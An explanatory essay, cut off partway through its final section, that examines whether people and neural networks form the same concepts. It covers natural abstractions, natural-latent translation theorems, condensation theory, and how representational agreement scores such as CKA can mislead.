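# Whether learners form the same abstractions only when they share data, tasks and senses

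## What convergence claims say and which conditions they leave open

Different learners often form the same concepts. People who have never met agree about what counts as a tree, and neural networks trained on photographs learn something very like the concept of an apple. Researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and AI safety study this convergence and disagree about how far it extends. Some expect any capable learner to end up with roughly the same concepts because of how the world is structured. Others hold a weaker view, called conditional convergence, that learners share concepts only to the extent that they share data, tasks, resolution and senses. A learner is any system that builds a model of its surroundings from observations, such as a person, a bat or a trained network. An abstraction is a summary of something that keeps only the small part of the information useful for predicting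 or acting elsewhere.

### Two learners and a gas

Suppose two learners watch the same gas in a sealed box. A full description of every molecule's position and velocity would be useless for prediction within moments, because collisions amplify the smallest error about where the molecules started. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, works through an idealised version in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), with perfectly elastic balls in place of molecules. Chaos wipes out all information about the balls except what the collisions conserve: their total energy, their number and the volume of the box. Both learners therefore arrive at temperature, because predicting what the gas will do to something outside it takes only a few numbers, and temperature is one of them.

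The variables that a learner can measure or trains on are its observables. Here they are the detailed states of different chunks of gas. Temperature is a latent variable, a quantity that a learner posits to explain its observables without observing it directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use temperature as their standard example of a natural latent, a latent variable with two special properties. Once a learner knows the temperature, the details of one chunk tell it nothing more about the details of a distant chunk. And each chunk alone is enough to work out the temperature. With X₁ and X₂ for the chunks and Λ for the temperature:

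P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ), and Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

In practice both properties hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a learner with such a latent variable can always translate it from another learner's model if the two already make the same predictions about the same observables.

That proviso is easy to miss in the gas example because the two learners have much in common. Both observed gas that had settled down. A learner that had observed gas only in explosions might have little use for a single temperature. Both wanted to predict something at a distance from the molecules, and both had instruments too coarse to follow individual molecules. A learner that could follow a dozen molecules through their next few collisions would want their velocities. Each learner also had some sense that responds to heat or pressure.

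A trained network encodes each input as a long list of numbers, the activity of its artificial neurons. This list, or vector, is the network's representation of the input, and researchers can inspect it. To compare two networks, they look at how each one arranges the inputs relative to one another, because neuron 40 in one network has nothing to do with neuron 40 in the other. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), two language models will probably both put "cat" near "dog" and "jellyfish" somewhere else, but they may differ on whether "dog" is closer to "cat" or to "wolf". An agreement score measures how similarly two networks arrange the same items.

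### The natural abstraction hypothesis

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides Wentworth's hypothesis into a claim about the world and a claim about minds. The first is that, for most systems, the information that matters far from the system is much smaller than the system's full description, and that these small summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use. The second is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn approximately the same summaries.

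Most details have no detectable effect at a distance. Lang, Chan and Jenner (2023) illustrate this in *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's work, with a mouse fleeing from a cat. Noise wipes out the effect of each moving hair before it can affect the mouse, but the cat's position and direction have stable effects, and the mouse would need to track them for many goals besides staying alive. If most learners have to predict similar things, they will discard similar details.

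In the comments under his 2021 post, Wentworth wrote that the "wide variety" of systems in his claim does not cover all intelligent systems, and that he was unsure which ones it does cover. He suspected that the answer involves limited computation and some kind of evolution, in a sense broad enough to include the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks. A year later, in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he said that his mathematics did not yet address the question. Lang, Chan and Jenner also describe the class of systems as "not yet clear".

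Wentworth has said more about data and tasks. People on an island near the equator may never see snow and so never use that abstraction. One commenter argued that concepts also depend heavily on the task and the tools. Traditional Polynesian navigators imagine a reference island and track its position against the stars, and Western anthropologists had great trouble understanding them. Wentworth accepted that what a learner cares about affects which abstractions it uses, and wrote that "indifference has a similar effect to lack of data." For example, an alien that observes Earth but cares about nothing on its surface will probably have no concept of a tree.

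Wentworth insists that the set of available abstractions is fixed and roughly discrete. In his view, a mind may have the concept of a tree or lack it, and it may split snow into many finer kinds, but no concept is arbitrarily close to "tree" and yet different from it. Data and tasks affect which abstractions a learner acquires, but not which ones are available. A commenter doubted this, and thought that concepts should shift continuously with small changes in a learner's values, algorithms, training environment or perceptual channels. Wentworth answered with the example of a scatter of points in six clumps. Different clustering algorithms will draw slightly different borders, and some will find two or three big clumps instead of six, but they will not produce every grouping in between. This argument is persuasive, but it assumes that the points really are clumped and that every algorithm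 gets the same points plotted on the same axes.

A learner's location also matters. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Wentworth about a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Wentworth agreed that the abstractions then differ with direction, since the episode is a good summary of the house only for someone inside that antenna's beam. "Relevant far away" therefore needs a direction and a channel, but the short statement of the hypothesis specifies neither. It also doesn't specify how fine a learner's measurements are.

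### The platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known claim of this kind in machine learning is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and modalities, are converging on one statistical model of reality. A training objective is the quantity that training improves, and it determines which distinctions a network is rewarded for making. A modality is a kind of input, such as text, images, sound or molecular structure. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Pictures and sentences are the shadows, and networks trained on either are supposed to recover the same world behind them.

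As evidence of convergence, Huh and colleagues reported that among 78 vision models, the more capable ones resembled each other more. On captioned pictures from Wikipedia, the better language models also agreed more closely with the better vision models. But agreement between language and vision models reached only 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or real difference. Researchers have since turned to what such scores mean. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* describes a 2026 re-examination of that question.

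Wentworth's hypothesis is vague about conditions. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis is more specific, saying that representations converge even when data, objectives and modalities differ, but the end of their paper qualifies this claim considerably. The mathematical argument strictly holds only when every observation is one-to-one, so that it preserves all the information about the event. Real senses lose some of that information; touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its colour. For such cases Huh and colleagues suggest a weaker version, in which agreement can rise only to a ceiling set by the information the two inputs share and the capacity of each model. They also restrict the argument to systems that must do well at many tasks, since a program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little use for a shared representation of reality.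 They concede, too, that developers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could push systems towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

The argument leaves out resolution, the smallest difference in space, time or quantity that a learner's observations can register. It assumes an idealised world of discrete events, each recorded without loss, so no instrument is too coarse to distinguish them.

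### Sharks, dolphins and the conditional view

Jan Kulveit, who works on alignment at Charles University in Prague, set out a rival reading in May 2026 in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*. He accepts that learners converge but doubts this shows that their abstractions are features of the world. His model is convergent evolution in biology. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors and much the same shape, because both needed to move fast through water without wasting energy. That shape also depends on a vertebral column, which evolved only once and which life in water does not require. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same sea without one and look nothing like sharks.

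Applied to learning, the comparison predicts that learners will share abstractions when they meet similar data, face similar pressures, try to do similar things and have a limited range of solutions. Some pressures are nearly universal. Computation always uses energy, so every learner benefits from compressing what it knows. For example, an atom-by-atom description of an apple has roughly 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, but for many purposes its position and momentum are enough.

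Learners can share their surroundings at four levels. All learners in this universe share its physics, including persistent objects, cause and effect, and the structure of space and time. Fewer share a scale, and human concepts centre on lengths of about a metre, times of about a second and masses of about a kilogram. Fewer still share sensors, and an animal that relies on sonar or smell will categorise things differently from one that relies on sight. The narrowest level is the human world of language and artefacts, which a system enters when it learns from data that people produced. Kulveit illustrates these levels with visiting aliens. He would expect aliens that shared only our physics to have concepts of arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects. If they also lived at a human scale in similar environments, he would expect them to have concepts of liquids, containers, tools and obstacles.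 He would expect concepts of chairs, money and promises mainly in aliens that had studied Earth or trained on human data.

### What agreement can and cannot settle

Two vision networks trained on photographs from the internet might both have a concept of an apple. They should agree if apples are a natural abstraction, but also if agreement comes from shared data and shared pressures. Agreement is almost certain on either view, so observing it doesn't change the odds between them. Quanta Magazine explains that strong models trained on the same dataset may only have learned the same quirks, and that agreement across different datasets, or better still different types of data, is harder to explain this way. Even so, a language model and a vision model are not very different learners, because people wrote the text and took the pictures, mostly of things that interest people. Alexei Efros, a Berkeley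 computer vision researcher who advised three of the four MIT authors and thinks they are wrong, points out that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contained very similar information by design.

A learner that lacks the concept of a tree doesn't count against Wentworth's claim, since he allows for islands without snow and aliens who aren't interested, but a learner with a concept close to "tree" but different from it would. Kulveit offers image classifiers as a possible example. Standard classifiers agree with people about ordinary photographs, but a change to the pixels that people barely notice can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster. He concludes that the classifier's abstraction was always somewhat different from people's. A defender of natural abstractions can answer that a system so easily fooled never learned the natural one, and the example does not rule that out.

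The first commenter under Kulveit's post could not clearly see how an abstraction that belongs to the world differs from one that all learners under similar pressures adopt, since the pressures in question, to predict well and to use little time and memory, apply to nearly every learner. On this reading, a selection pressure is itself a fact about the world, much like the resistance of water. The commenter still expected learners with different senses to share many abstractions, along with a few peculiar ones. I think this narrows the dispute but doesn't settle it.

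It is still unclear whether those two pressures are enough, or whether learners also need to share a scale, a set of senses or a human upbringing. The commenter accepted that if they do, the hypothesis loses the strength that made it interesting.

A later exchange under the post suggests where the extra conditions will matter. One commenter observed that clusters depend on the axes, since colours that are close together when coded by red, green and blue may be far apart when coded by hue, saturation and lightness. Another replied that information theory does not depend on the choice of axes, and that almost any one-to-one redescription preserves the same concept, even if the visible clusters disappear. That seems right, and it covers differences in units or coding, but not a sensor that discards information, because later processing cannot recover it. Huh and colleagues ran into the same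 limit when they assumed that observations are one-to-one.

*Convergence of abstractions*, by the research group Dovetail, gives two reasons why this matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. People's values are about things like pain and freedom, so a system needs abstractions close enough to the human ones to pursue those values. And anyone who wants to understand a network's inner workings has to translate them into human terms. Both are easier if the world determines which abstractions learners form. Some people already rely heavily on this strong view. In a 2026 *Dialogue* on whether good is a natural abstraction, one speaker argues that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading language models grasped what it is to be good and no longer merely mirrored human values. Kulveit accepts that a model such as Claude Opus 3 may be genuinely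 good, but worries that its idea of goodness may match the human one only within a narrow range. If so, strong optimisation could make the two diverge, and handing control to such systems would be a fragile plan.

### Questions to ask about a particular pair

Whoever has to judge one pair of learners, say a doctor and a network that reads X-rays, needs answers to these questions:

1. Do the two make the same predictions about some common set of observables, and do those observables have a natural latent?
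2. If someone reports a high agreement score, which items went into it, and how high would two unrelated systems score?
3. Did the two learn from the same data, or from data that people had already sorted by human concepts?
4. What did training reward each of them for telling apart?
5. What is the smallest difference that each can register?
6. Which senses does each have, and what does each sense lose?
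7. Does the network draw on data or sensors that the doctor lacks, and how much of its skill depends on them?
8. What is the agreement for? Reading ordinary scans together asks less of a shared concept of illness than letting a machine optimise for health.

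## What the translation theorems assume the two learners share

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that two learners make the same predictions about the same observables. The learners, Alice and Bob, reason by the rules of probability. Alice could be a person and Bob a network. Alice's model contains a latent variable, and she wants a guarantee that anyone who could read Bob's latent variable could work out hers from it, whatever Bob's turns out to be. This is hard to guarantee because two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and have completely different contents, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous.

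### Premises and proof

Alice and Bob must divide some part of the world into the same two pieces, X₁ and X₂, and give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂. The pieces usually lie apart in space or time, like the chunks of gas, though the mathematics doesn't require it. The two learners may disagree about anything else they observe.

Each learner's latent variable must also account for the whole connection between the two pieces, as temperature does for two distant chunks of gas. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. It applies to each learner's model, so nobody has to check whether the pieces of the world really are independent given that variable. The condition is weak enough that Bob can meet it without positing anything hidden. If he simply predicts X₂ from X₁, then X₁ itself serves as his latent variable, because once X₁ is known, there is no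 connection between X₁ and X₂ left to explain.

Alice gets her guarantee if her latent variable is a natural latent, which also requires redundancy, meaning that either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out the variable. If X₁ and X₂ are small patches of the frame in a photograph of a bicycle, the frame's colour is redundant because either patch shows it, but the number of wheels can't be worked out from such a patch.

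With Λᴬ for Alice's latent variable and Λᴮ for Bob's, the core of the theorem is:

if X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λᴮ, and Λᴬ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), then Λᴬ = g(Λᴮ) for some function g.

The proof is short when everything holds exactly. Given any value of Bob's latent variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything computed from X₁ is independent of anything computed from X₂. Alice can compute her latent variable from either piece alone, so it must be independent of itself, which is true only of a constant. Alice's latent variable therefore has only one possible value for each value of Bob's.

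The guarantee is only that Bob's latent variable determines Alice's, though if both are natural latents, each determines the other. Bob's may contain far more information than Alice's. This is convenient for someone who hopes to find a human concept inside an AI system, because only the human concept has to be redundant. The system's latent variable can contain any amount of extra information, provided that it mediates.

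Redundancy is also necessary. Suppose that Alice's latent variable mediates but that she can't compute it from X₁. Bob is free to take X₁ as his latent variable, and then his doesn't determine hers. The same goes for X₂. A guarantee that holds against every possible Bob therefore requires Alice's latent variable to be a function of each piece, and so to be natural. (Alice's must mediate too, or she could satisfy the guarantee with a constant, which anyone can work out from anything.)

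Without a natural latent, Alice loses the guarantee, but a particular Bob may still share her concept. Real learners are not chosen to make translation fail, and Wentworth and Lorell expect many of them to land on natural latents anyway. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, which should favor it in systems that must pass their predictions through a narrow channel. It is also the largest redundant variable, which should favor it in systems that must cope with the loss of any one input. They offer this as intuition, and the theorem doesn't depend on it.

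### How much error the guarantee tolerates

Exact natural latents are rare, so a theorem that required them would be of little use. The 2025 theorem includes error terms, so it also covers approximate ones, and it needs only two variables. An earlier result of Wentworth's held only for infinitely many variables, which made it hard to apply to ordinary objects such as trees or windows.

The errors are in bits of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has one bit, and a variable whose value you already know has none. The redundancy error ε_red is the uncertainty about Alice's latent variable that remains for someone who has seen only one of the pieces, taking the worse piece. The mediation error ε_med is the amount of connection between the pieces that Bob's latent variable leaves unexplained. Then

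H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where the left side is the uncertainty about Alice's latent variable that remains for someone who knows Bob's.

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which Carol has a coin of unknown bias and initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly because the flips are independent once you know it. The median is nearly redundant because the two batches will give the same answer unless the bias is very close to one half. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so the two medians are likely to differ only in about 6% of the range. In that part of the range, the second batch leaves nearly one bit of uncertainty about the first median. An exact calculation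 gives a redundancy error of 0.058 bits.

The mediation error is zero, so the bound is twice 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Someone whose model of the coin contains only its bias can therefore work out Carol's median almost completely, whereas without the bias they would have a full bit of uncertainty about it. The bound falls further, to 0.058 bits, because Carol's first batch determines its own median exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors counts.

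### Shapes and colours

Let X₁ be the shape of an object, round or square, and X₂ its colour, red or blue. Both values of each variable are equally common, so each reading carries one bit. Alice has a concept, "kind", which sorts the objects into two groups. Whether Bob must have it too depends entirely on which objects the two of them have met.

Suppose that round objects are always red and square ones always blue. You can tell an object's kind from either its shape or its colour, so "kind" is redundant. Once you know the kind, shape and colour are both fixed and learning one gives no further information about the other, so kind also mediates between them. It is therefore a natural latent that contains exactly one bit, and any latent variable Bob uses to explain the match between shape and colour must determine it.

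Suppose instead that shape and colour are independent. Bob's model then needs no latent variable, because there is no connection between them to explain. Alice can still use "kind" to mean roundness. Bob can see roundness too, but no latent variable in his model determines it, and a third learner could just as reasonably use "kind" to mean redness.

The case in between is the most like ordinary life. Let shape and colour match 90% of the time, and let "kind" mean shape. Someone who sees only the colour will guess the kind correctly nine times in ten, which leaves

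−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

of uncertainty. Doubling this gives a bound of 0.94 bits, for a concept that has only one bit to begin with.

| Shape and colour match | Information they share | Redundancy error of "kind" | Stated bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| 90% of the time | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.94 bits |
| Half the time (independent) | 0 | 1 bit | 2 bits, which excludes nothing |

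As with Carol's median, one of the two errors is zero, because shape gives the kind exactly. The tighter bound is therefore 0.47 bits, and Bob can reach it by taking colour as his latent variable. Alice could also improve her concept by redefining it as a hidden kind that shape and colour both copy, each with an independent error rate of about 5%. Each reading then leaves about 0.30 bits of uncertainty about the hidden kind, so the stated bound drops to about 0.60 bits, although no definition removes the error.

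*Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a 2026 post that connects natural latents with older information theory, explains why. It takes the same case, a fair bit and a copy that is wrong 10% of the time, and measures what they have in common in three ways. The two bits share 0.53 bits of information, meaning that seeing one removes that much uncertainty about the other. The simplest variable that explains the whole connection, which is the hidden kind just described, carries 0.87 bits of information about the readings. The third measure is how much information Alice and Bob could each compute from their own bit and be certain to agree on. It is zero, because when every combination of values is possible, however unlikely, the only function on which they are certain to agree is a constant. An exact natural latent exists only when the three measures are equal. If a random bit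 replaces an otherwise perfect copy 1% of the time, the two bits still share 0.955 bits of information, but they no longer have an exact natural latent.

How much this matters depends on the concept. A sequel, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, models the recordings of two cameras in opposite corners of a room as two correlated bell curves. It counts as error any information about a concept that the second camera would add to the first. If the concept has to explain all of the correlation, this error grows toward half a bit per camera as the views become more alike, and falls to zero only when the views are identical. A concept that leaves a little of the correlation unexplained does better, but for very similar views the best compromise still has about a fifth of a bit of each kind of error, the unexplained correlation and the added information.

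If Alice and Bob each roll the same loaded die many times, Bob's rolls double Alice's sample and halve the variance of her estimate of the loading. This gives her the same half bit of information, no matter how many rolls she has already seen. So the precise bias of Carol's coin never becomes fully redundant, though which side comes up more often nearly does.

According to the post, two observers with different views never hold exactly the same concept. That is correct for noisy views, but losing half a bit is serious only when the concept carries few bits. Two cameras that share ten bits about a room would lose a twentieth of that. The shape-and-colour case is discouraging because the concept is so small relative to the noise.

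### When the data are only nearly the same

In each of those cases Alice and Bob had met the same objects. If Alice instead grew up among objects whose shape and colour always match, and Bob among objects where the two are unrelated, each would have an accurate model of what they saw, but they would give different probabilities to the combination "round and blue", so the theorem wouldn't apply to them. One might hope that a small difference in the data changes the concepts only slightly.

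*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) shows that two learners can have very different natural latents even when a little evidence would change either one's mind. Its counterexample is a cable that carries million-bit messages. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the cable is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰, so about 50 bits of evidence would convert either of them, which is tiny compared with the message. Yet Alice's natural latent is the entire message and Bob's is empty, and both satisfy the conditions for a natural latent to an excellent approximation.

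When the cable works, Bob's total prediction loss over the whole message is only about 50 bits higher than Alice's, because he gives a small chance to the cable working. This is a problem for comparing learners by how well they predict, since an average score per bit would hardly distinguish the two.

One reader of the post questioned whether this is a defect. A short paper with a decisive experiment can change how a neuroscientist divides up the brain, and it seems right that so little evidence can do this. Alice and Bob live in different worlds as far as they know, so they ought to have different concepts. The same reader doubted that a person's experience and a language model's training data differ in the way that the two theories of the cable do. Both points are reasonable, but they mean that the measure of closeness is wrong, and nobody has yet supplied a better one that would let an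 outsider check whether two learners' data are close enough.

In one attempted repair, Wentworth and Lorell construct a particular natural latent by redrawing each variable at random from its distribution given the others. In the cable example, the two latent variables built this way still differ by about a million bits in content, but Alice and Bob now agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value implies about the message. The construction also gives a general bound, which Wentworth and Lorell call mediocre because it gets worse as the number of variables grows.

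Another approach replaces probabilities with computer programs. *A Solomonoff inductor walks into a bar* describes two ideal reasoners of this sort, a customer and a bartender. The customer points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one, the bartender checks by pointing at a drawing on the menu, and the customer gets the right drink. The two already sort drinks in the same way. Wentworth regards this version as more robust to differences between the learners, but, as a reader objected, both still have to see the same data points.

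### What falls outside the theorem

The theorem doesn't apply to a learner that never models X₁ and X₂. Someone who has never registered colour assigns no probability to "round and blue", so Alice has nothing to agree with. A network with extra sensors can still share X₁ and X₂ with people. Whatever it posits for the rest, the theorem covers the shared part, but only that part.

How the data are divided into pieces also matters. If 1,000 rolls of a loaded die are divided into single rolls, each piece gives almost no information about the loading, and the theorem's strict form of redundancy fails badly. If the same rolls are divided into the first 500 and the last 500, each half gives nearly the same estimate, so the loading becomes a fairly good natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell recommend large pieces for this reason, and simply assume that Alice and Bob can find a division that suits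 them both.

Not all human concepts are redundant. Temperature fits the theorem well because every part of a settled gas has the same temperature. But two separate observations of a person who made a promise rarely each reveal whether the promise was sincere. People care a great deal about concepts like sincerity, but the theorem guarantees nothing about a concept that no single observation reveals, even if every person and every AI system has it.

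The theorem proves that a function g exists that turns Bob's latent variable into Alice's, but it doesn't limit how complicated g is or how many examples it takes to learn it. Suppose Bob stores the temperature of the gas in encrypted form. Each code corresponds to exactly one temperature, so his latent variable determines Alice's perfectly and every condition holds, but without the key she may never work out the translation.

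Wentworth and Lorell accept that learners who want to communicate must still do the "hard work" of discovering which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world. Trained networks add another difficulty, because their latent variables are unlabeled and proving what a network learns from training requires further premises. Wentworth has warned that anyone trying to apply this mathematics directly to language models is probably confused about it.

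### Condensation

One latent variable over two pieces is an oversimplified model of how people think. People have concepts at many levels, such as animal, dog and this particular dog, and each applies to a different range of observations. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) deals with whole systems of latent variables. According to *Elementary condensation*, an introduction to the paper, its claim is roughly that there is a right answer about which concepts are in the data, and that any two agents who divide the data up well enough will agree on it.

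Eisenstat starts from a list of given variables, which the learner has to account for. These may be sensor readings or questions for the learner to answer. The learner spreads its information about them over several latent variables and labels each latent variable with the given variables it helps to reconstruct. A latent variable labelled with only one given variable holds details specific to that variable, while one labelled with all of them holds what they have in common. To reconstruct a given variable, the learner combines every latent variable labelled with it.

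Ordinary compression aims at the shortest total description, and it may scramble everything together, so that answering one small question means unpacking the whole file. Eisenstat instead counts how much the learner must look up to answer a particular set of questions. Write Λ_S for the latent variable labelled with the set S. For any set B of given variables, the conditioned score is

score(B) = the sum of H(Λ_S | all Λ_T with T strictly larger than S and containing it), over every S that overlaps B.

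So each latent variable relevant to B adds to the score only the information not already determined by the more general ones above it. The score is at least H(X_B), the entropy of the given variables in B, because the latent variables in the sum are enough to reconstruct them. A condensation is perfect when the score equals H(X_B) for every B.

The example of shapes and colours illustrates the score. If shape and colour always match, the learner should store one bit labelled with both. It then reads one bit to look up the shape, the colour or both, which is the minimum in each case. A learner that stored them separately would have to read two bits to look up both. If shape and colour are independent, separate storage achieves the minimum, whereas a learner that stored everything under a joint label would have to read two bits to look up either one.

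At 90%, no arrangement is perfect. The learner might store the shape under the joint label and record under colour whether the object is an exception. Shape alone then takes one bit and the pair takes 1.47 bits, both the minimum. But colour alone also takes 1.47 bits, when it should take one. The extra 0.47 bits is again the redundancy error of "kind".

A condensation is perfect under two conditions, which closely resemble redundancy and mediation. First, the learner must be able to work out each latent variable from any single given variable on its label. Second, the latent variables must be independent of one another except for dependence that comes from the more general ones above them.

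Two learners with perfect condensations of the same given variables need not share each individual latent variable. Eisenstat's theorem guarantees that, for any set of given variables, a latent variable together with all the more general ones above it determines the corresponding collection in the other learner's model, and vice versa. For example, suppose the given variables are the senders' full addresses on two bundles of letters, all posted within one country, with each bundle coming from a single town. Both learners store the country under a label that covers every letter. For each bundle, one learner stores the town's name, and the other stores its rank by population among the country's towns. "Third largest" doesn't identify a town on its own, but once the country is known, the name and the rank each determine the other.

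Natural latents are a special case. Given a natural latent Λ over some variables, store Λ under a label that covers all of them, store each variable's own value under its private label, and leave everything else empty. The score for a set B is then

H(Λ) + the sum of H(Xᵢ | Λ) over the variables in B = H(Λ) + H(X_B | Λ) = H(X_B) + H(Λ | X_B) = H(X_B).

The first step uses mediation and the last uses redundancy, so the condensation is perfect. Because nothing lies above the most general latent variable, Eisenstat's theorem implies that two learners' natural latents determine each other. Wentworth and Lorell proved this result for the case where both latents are natural. Conversely, a good condensation contains many approximate natural latents, though usually of a weaker kind that a learner can recover from all but one of the variables but not from each one alone.

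### Where condensation needs help from the learner

Some data can't be condensed perfectly. Take two light switches and a lamp that is on when exactly one of the switches is up. If each switch is independently up half the time, knowing the state of any one of the three doesn't help you predict either of the others, so no two have any shared information to store. Yet any two determine the third. Storing all three separately therefore takes three bits when two would do. No arrangement works perfectly for every set of questions, and these data have no natural latent either.

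For data that come close, Eisenstat has a more general theorem that limits how far two condensations can differ. In practice, according to *Research directions in condensation*, his 2026 survey of the open problems, two learners' latent variables match one to one if both condensations are nearly perfect and well separated, meaning that no two of a learner's latent variables apply to nearly the same set of observations. Without that separation, the theorem implies only that each of one learner's latent variables is determined by a small group of the other's.

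A random walk, such as a price that moves up or down by one step at every moment, shows the difference. One learner summarises the price's history by its value at the halfway point and then at the quarters. Another cuts the history at a third and two thirds, and then cuts each part again. In both cases, once you know the price at a cut, knowing the path before it doesn't help you predict the path after it. The two summaries share no entries, but a few entries from one are enough to estimate any entry in the other fairly well. It would be odd to say either that these learners have the same concepts or that their concepts are unrelated.

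Eisenstat expects similar trouble with an ordinary scene. A learner might have one latent variable for the rough position and shape of a tree and others for its branches. If a branch is tiny compared with the tree, the learner can infer the tree without looking at that branch, and the two concepts separate cleanly. If the branch is large, the learner needs to see it to get the tree's shape right, so information about one is mixed into the other and the theorem's bounds weaken. His worked example of a nearly perfect condensation is a set of loaded dice whose rolls are added in pairs, and he says that less artificial examples would help. Until someone finds them, it remains unclear how much of the world that people and machines see falls under the strong form of the theorem.

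The most important help comes from the choice of the given variables, because the theorem compares learners that condense the same ones. Given the two bundles of letters, a postal clerk needs to account for addresses and will arrive at countries and towns, while a handwriting expert needs to account for pen strokes and will arrive at writers and perhaps schools of penmanship. Even if both condense perfectly, the theorem doesn't require either to have the other's concepts. Wentworth had conceded, when he discussed the alien indifferent to trees, that what a learner cares about makes a difference, and the choice of variables brings this back as a premise of the theorem.

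In the approximate theory, the number of observations is a poor guide to how informative they are. The colours of a hundred points crowded together reveal less about an object's outline than the colours of a hundred points scattered across the object. Eisenstat suggests a more flexible rule in which the theorist specifies which sets of observations are informative enough. He adds that it would be more satisfying if that choice were approximately unique.

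Both theories therefore prove convergence under certain conditions. The learners must model the same variables, give them the same probabilities, divide them in the same way and fully explain the connections between them, and the concept must be recoverable from separate parts of the data. For example, if a doctor and a neural network both model an X-ray and a blood test, agree about how often each pair of results occurs, and can each fully explain why the results go together, then the network's latent variable must determine the doctor's concept of pneumonia to the extent that either test alone reveals the illness. A network trained only on X-rays has no model of the blood test, so this guarantee no longer holds. Dividing the image itself, such as into the left and right lungs, might still work, but only for an illness that shows in both.

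## Measuring whether two networks agree, and how the scores mislead

The theorems compare latent variables that are already defined. With trained networks, researchers usually have only the networks' representations of the same items, or of matched pairs such as a photograph and its caption, and must compute an agreement score from those.

The comparison starts with a kernel, a function that says how similar two items are according to one network. The simplest kernel multiplies the two representations number by number and adds up the products:

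K(i, j) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩,

where f(xᵢ) is the network's representation of item i. For N items, this gives a table with N rows and N columns. Researchers can compare the tables of two networks even if one network has 768 neurons in a layer and the other has 4,096.

### Two scores

To compute the mutual nearest-neighbour score for two networks, researchers list each item's ten nearest neighbours in each network and count how many appear on both lists. If a photograph of a beach shares two of its ten neighbours with its caption, it scores 0.2. The final score is the average over all items. Huh and colleagues' best result between language and vision models, 0.16, means that a picture and its caption shared 1.6 of their ten neighbours on average.

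Two unrelated networks compared on N items would score 10/(N − 1) on average, because each neighbour on one list has that chance of being on the other. With 1,000 items this is about 0.01, so a score of 0.2 is about twenty times the chance level, but with 51 items the chance level is itself 0.2.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole tables. After subtracting each network's average representation, researchers multiply the matching entries of the two tables, add up the products and divide by the overall size of the tables:

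CKA = Σ Kᴬ(i, j) Kᴮ(i, j) / √( Σ Kᴬ(i, j)² · Σ Kᴮ(i, j)² )

The result is 1 if the tables are identical apart from scale.

The two scores can differ widely on the same networks. Suppose that networks A and B each place six items along a line:

| | Cat | Dog | Jellyfish | Squid | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

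Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so with one neighbour per list the score is 1, the maximum. CKA is only 0.25 because the networks arrange the same groups differently. The sea creatures are between the pets and the vehicles in A, while the pets are in the middle in B.

### Why bigger networks score higher

The main evidence for the platonic hypothesis is that agreement rises as models become more capable. But more capable models are usually wider (more numbers in each representation) and deeper (more layers). *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that greater width and depth can raise agreement scores even when two networks have nothing in common.

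Width mainly affects CKA and similar scores. In a space with many dimensions, a small set of items tends to end up with every item about equally far from every other, and any two tables like that look much the same. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA for items paired at random:

chance CKA = √(dᴬ · dᴮ) / (N − 1),

where dᴬ and dᴮ are the effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions over which each network spreads its items. If both are 200, two networks score 0.2 by chance on 1,001 items. The chance level of the neighbour score depends only on the number of items and the length of the lists.

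Depth can inflate the reported score. Each layer has its own representation, and nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A network with 32 layers and one with 24 give 768 comparisons, and the highest of 768 scores will usually be larger by chance than the highest of 50.

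Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the pairs, so that the photograph of the beach might go with a caption about a tractor. They recompute the score for a few hundred shuffles and set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

where s is the original score, or zero if s is below τ. When s is the highest score over all layers, every shuffle has to go through the same search, with one shuffled order for all layers.

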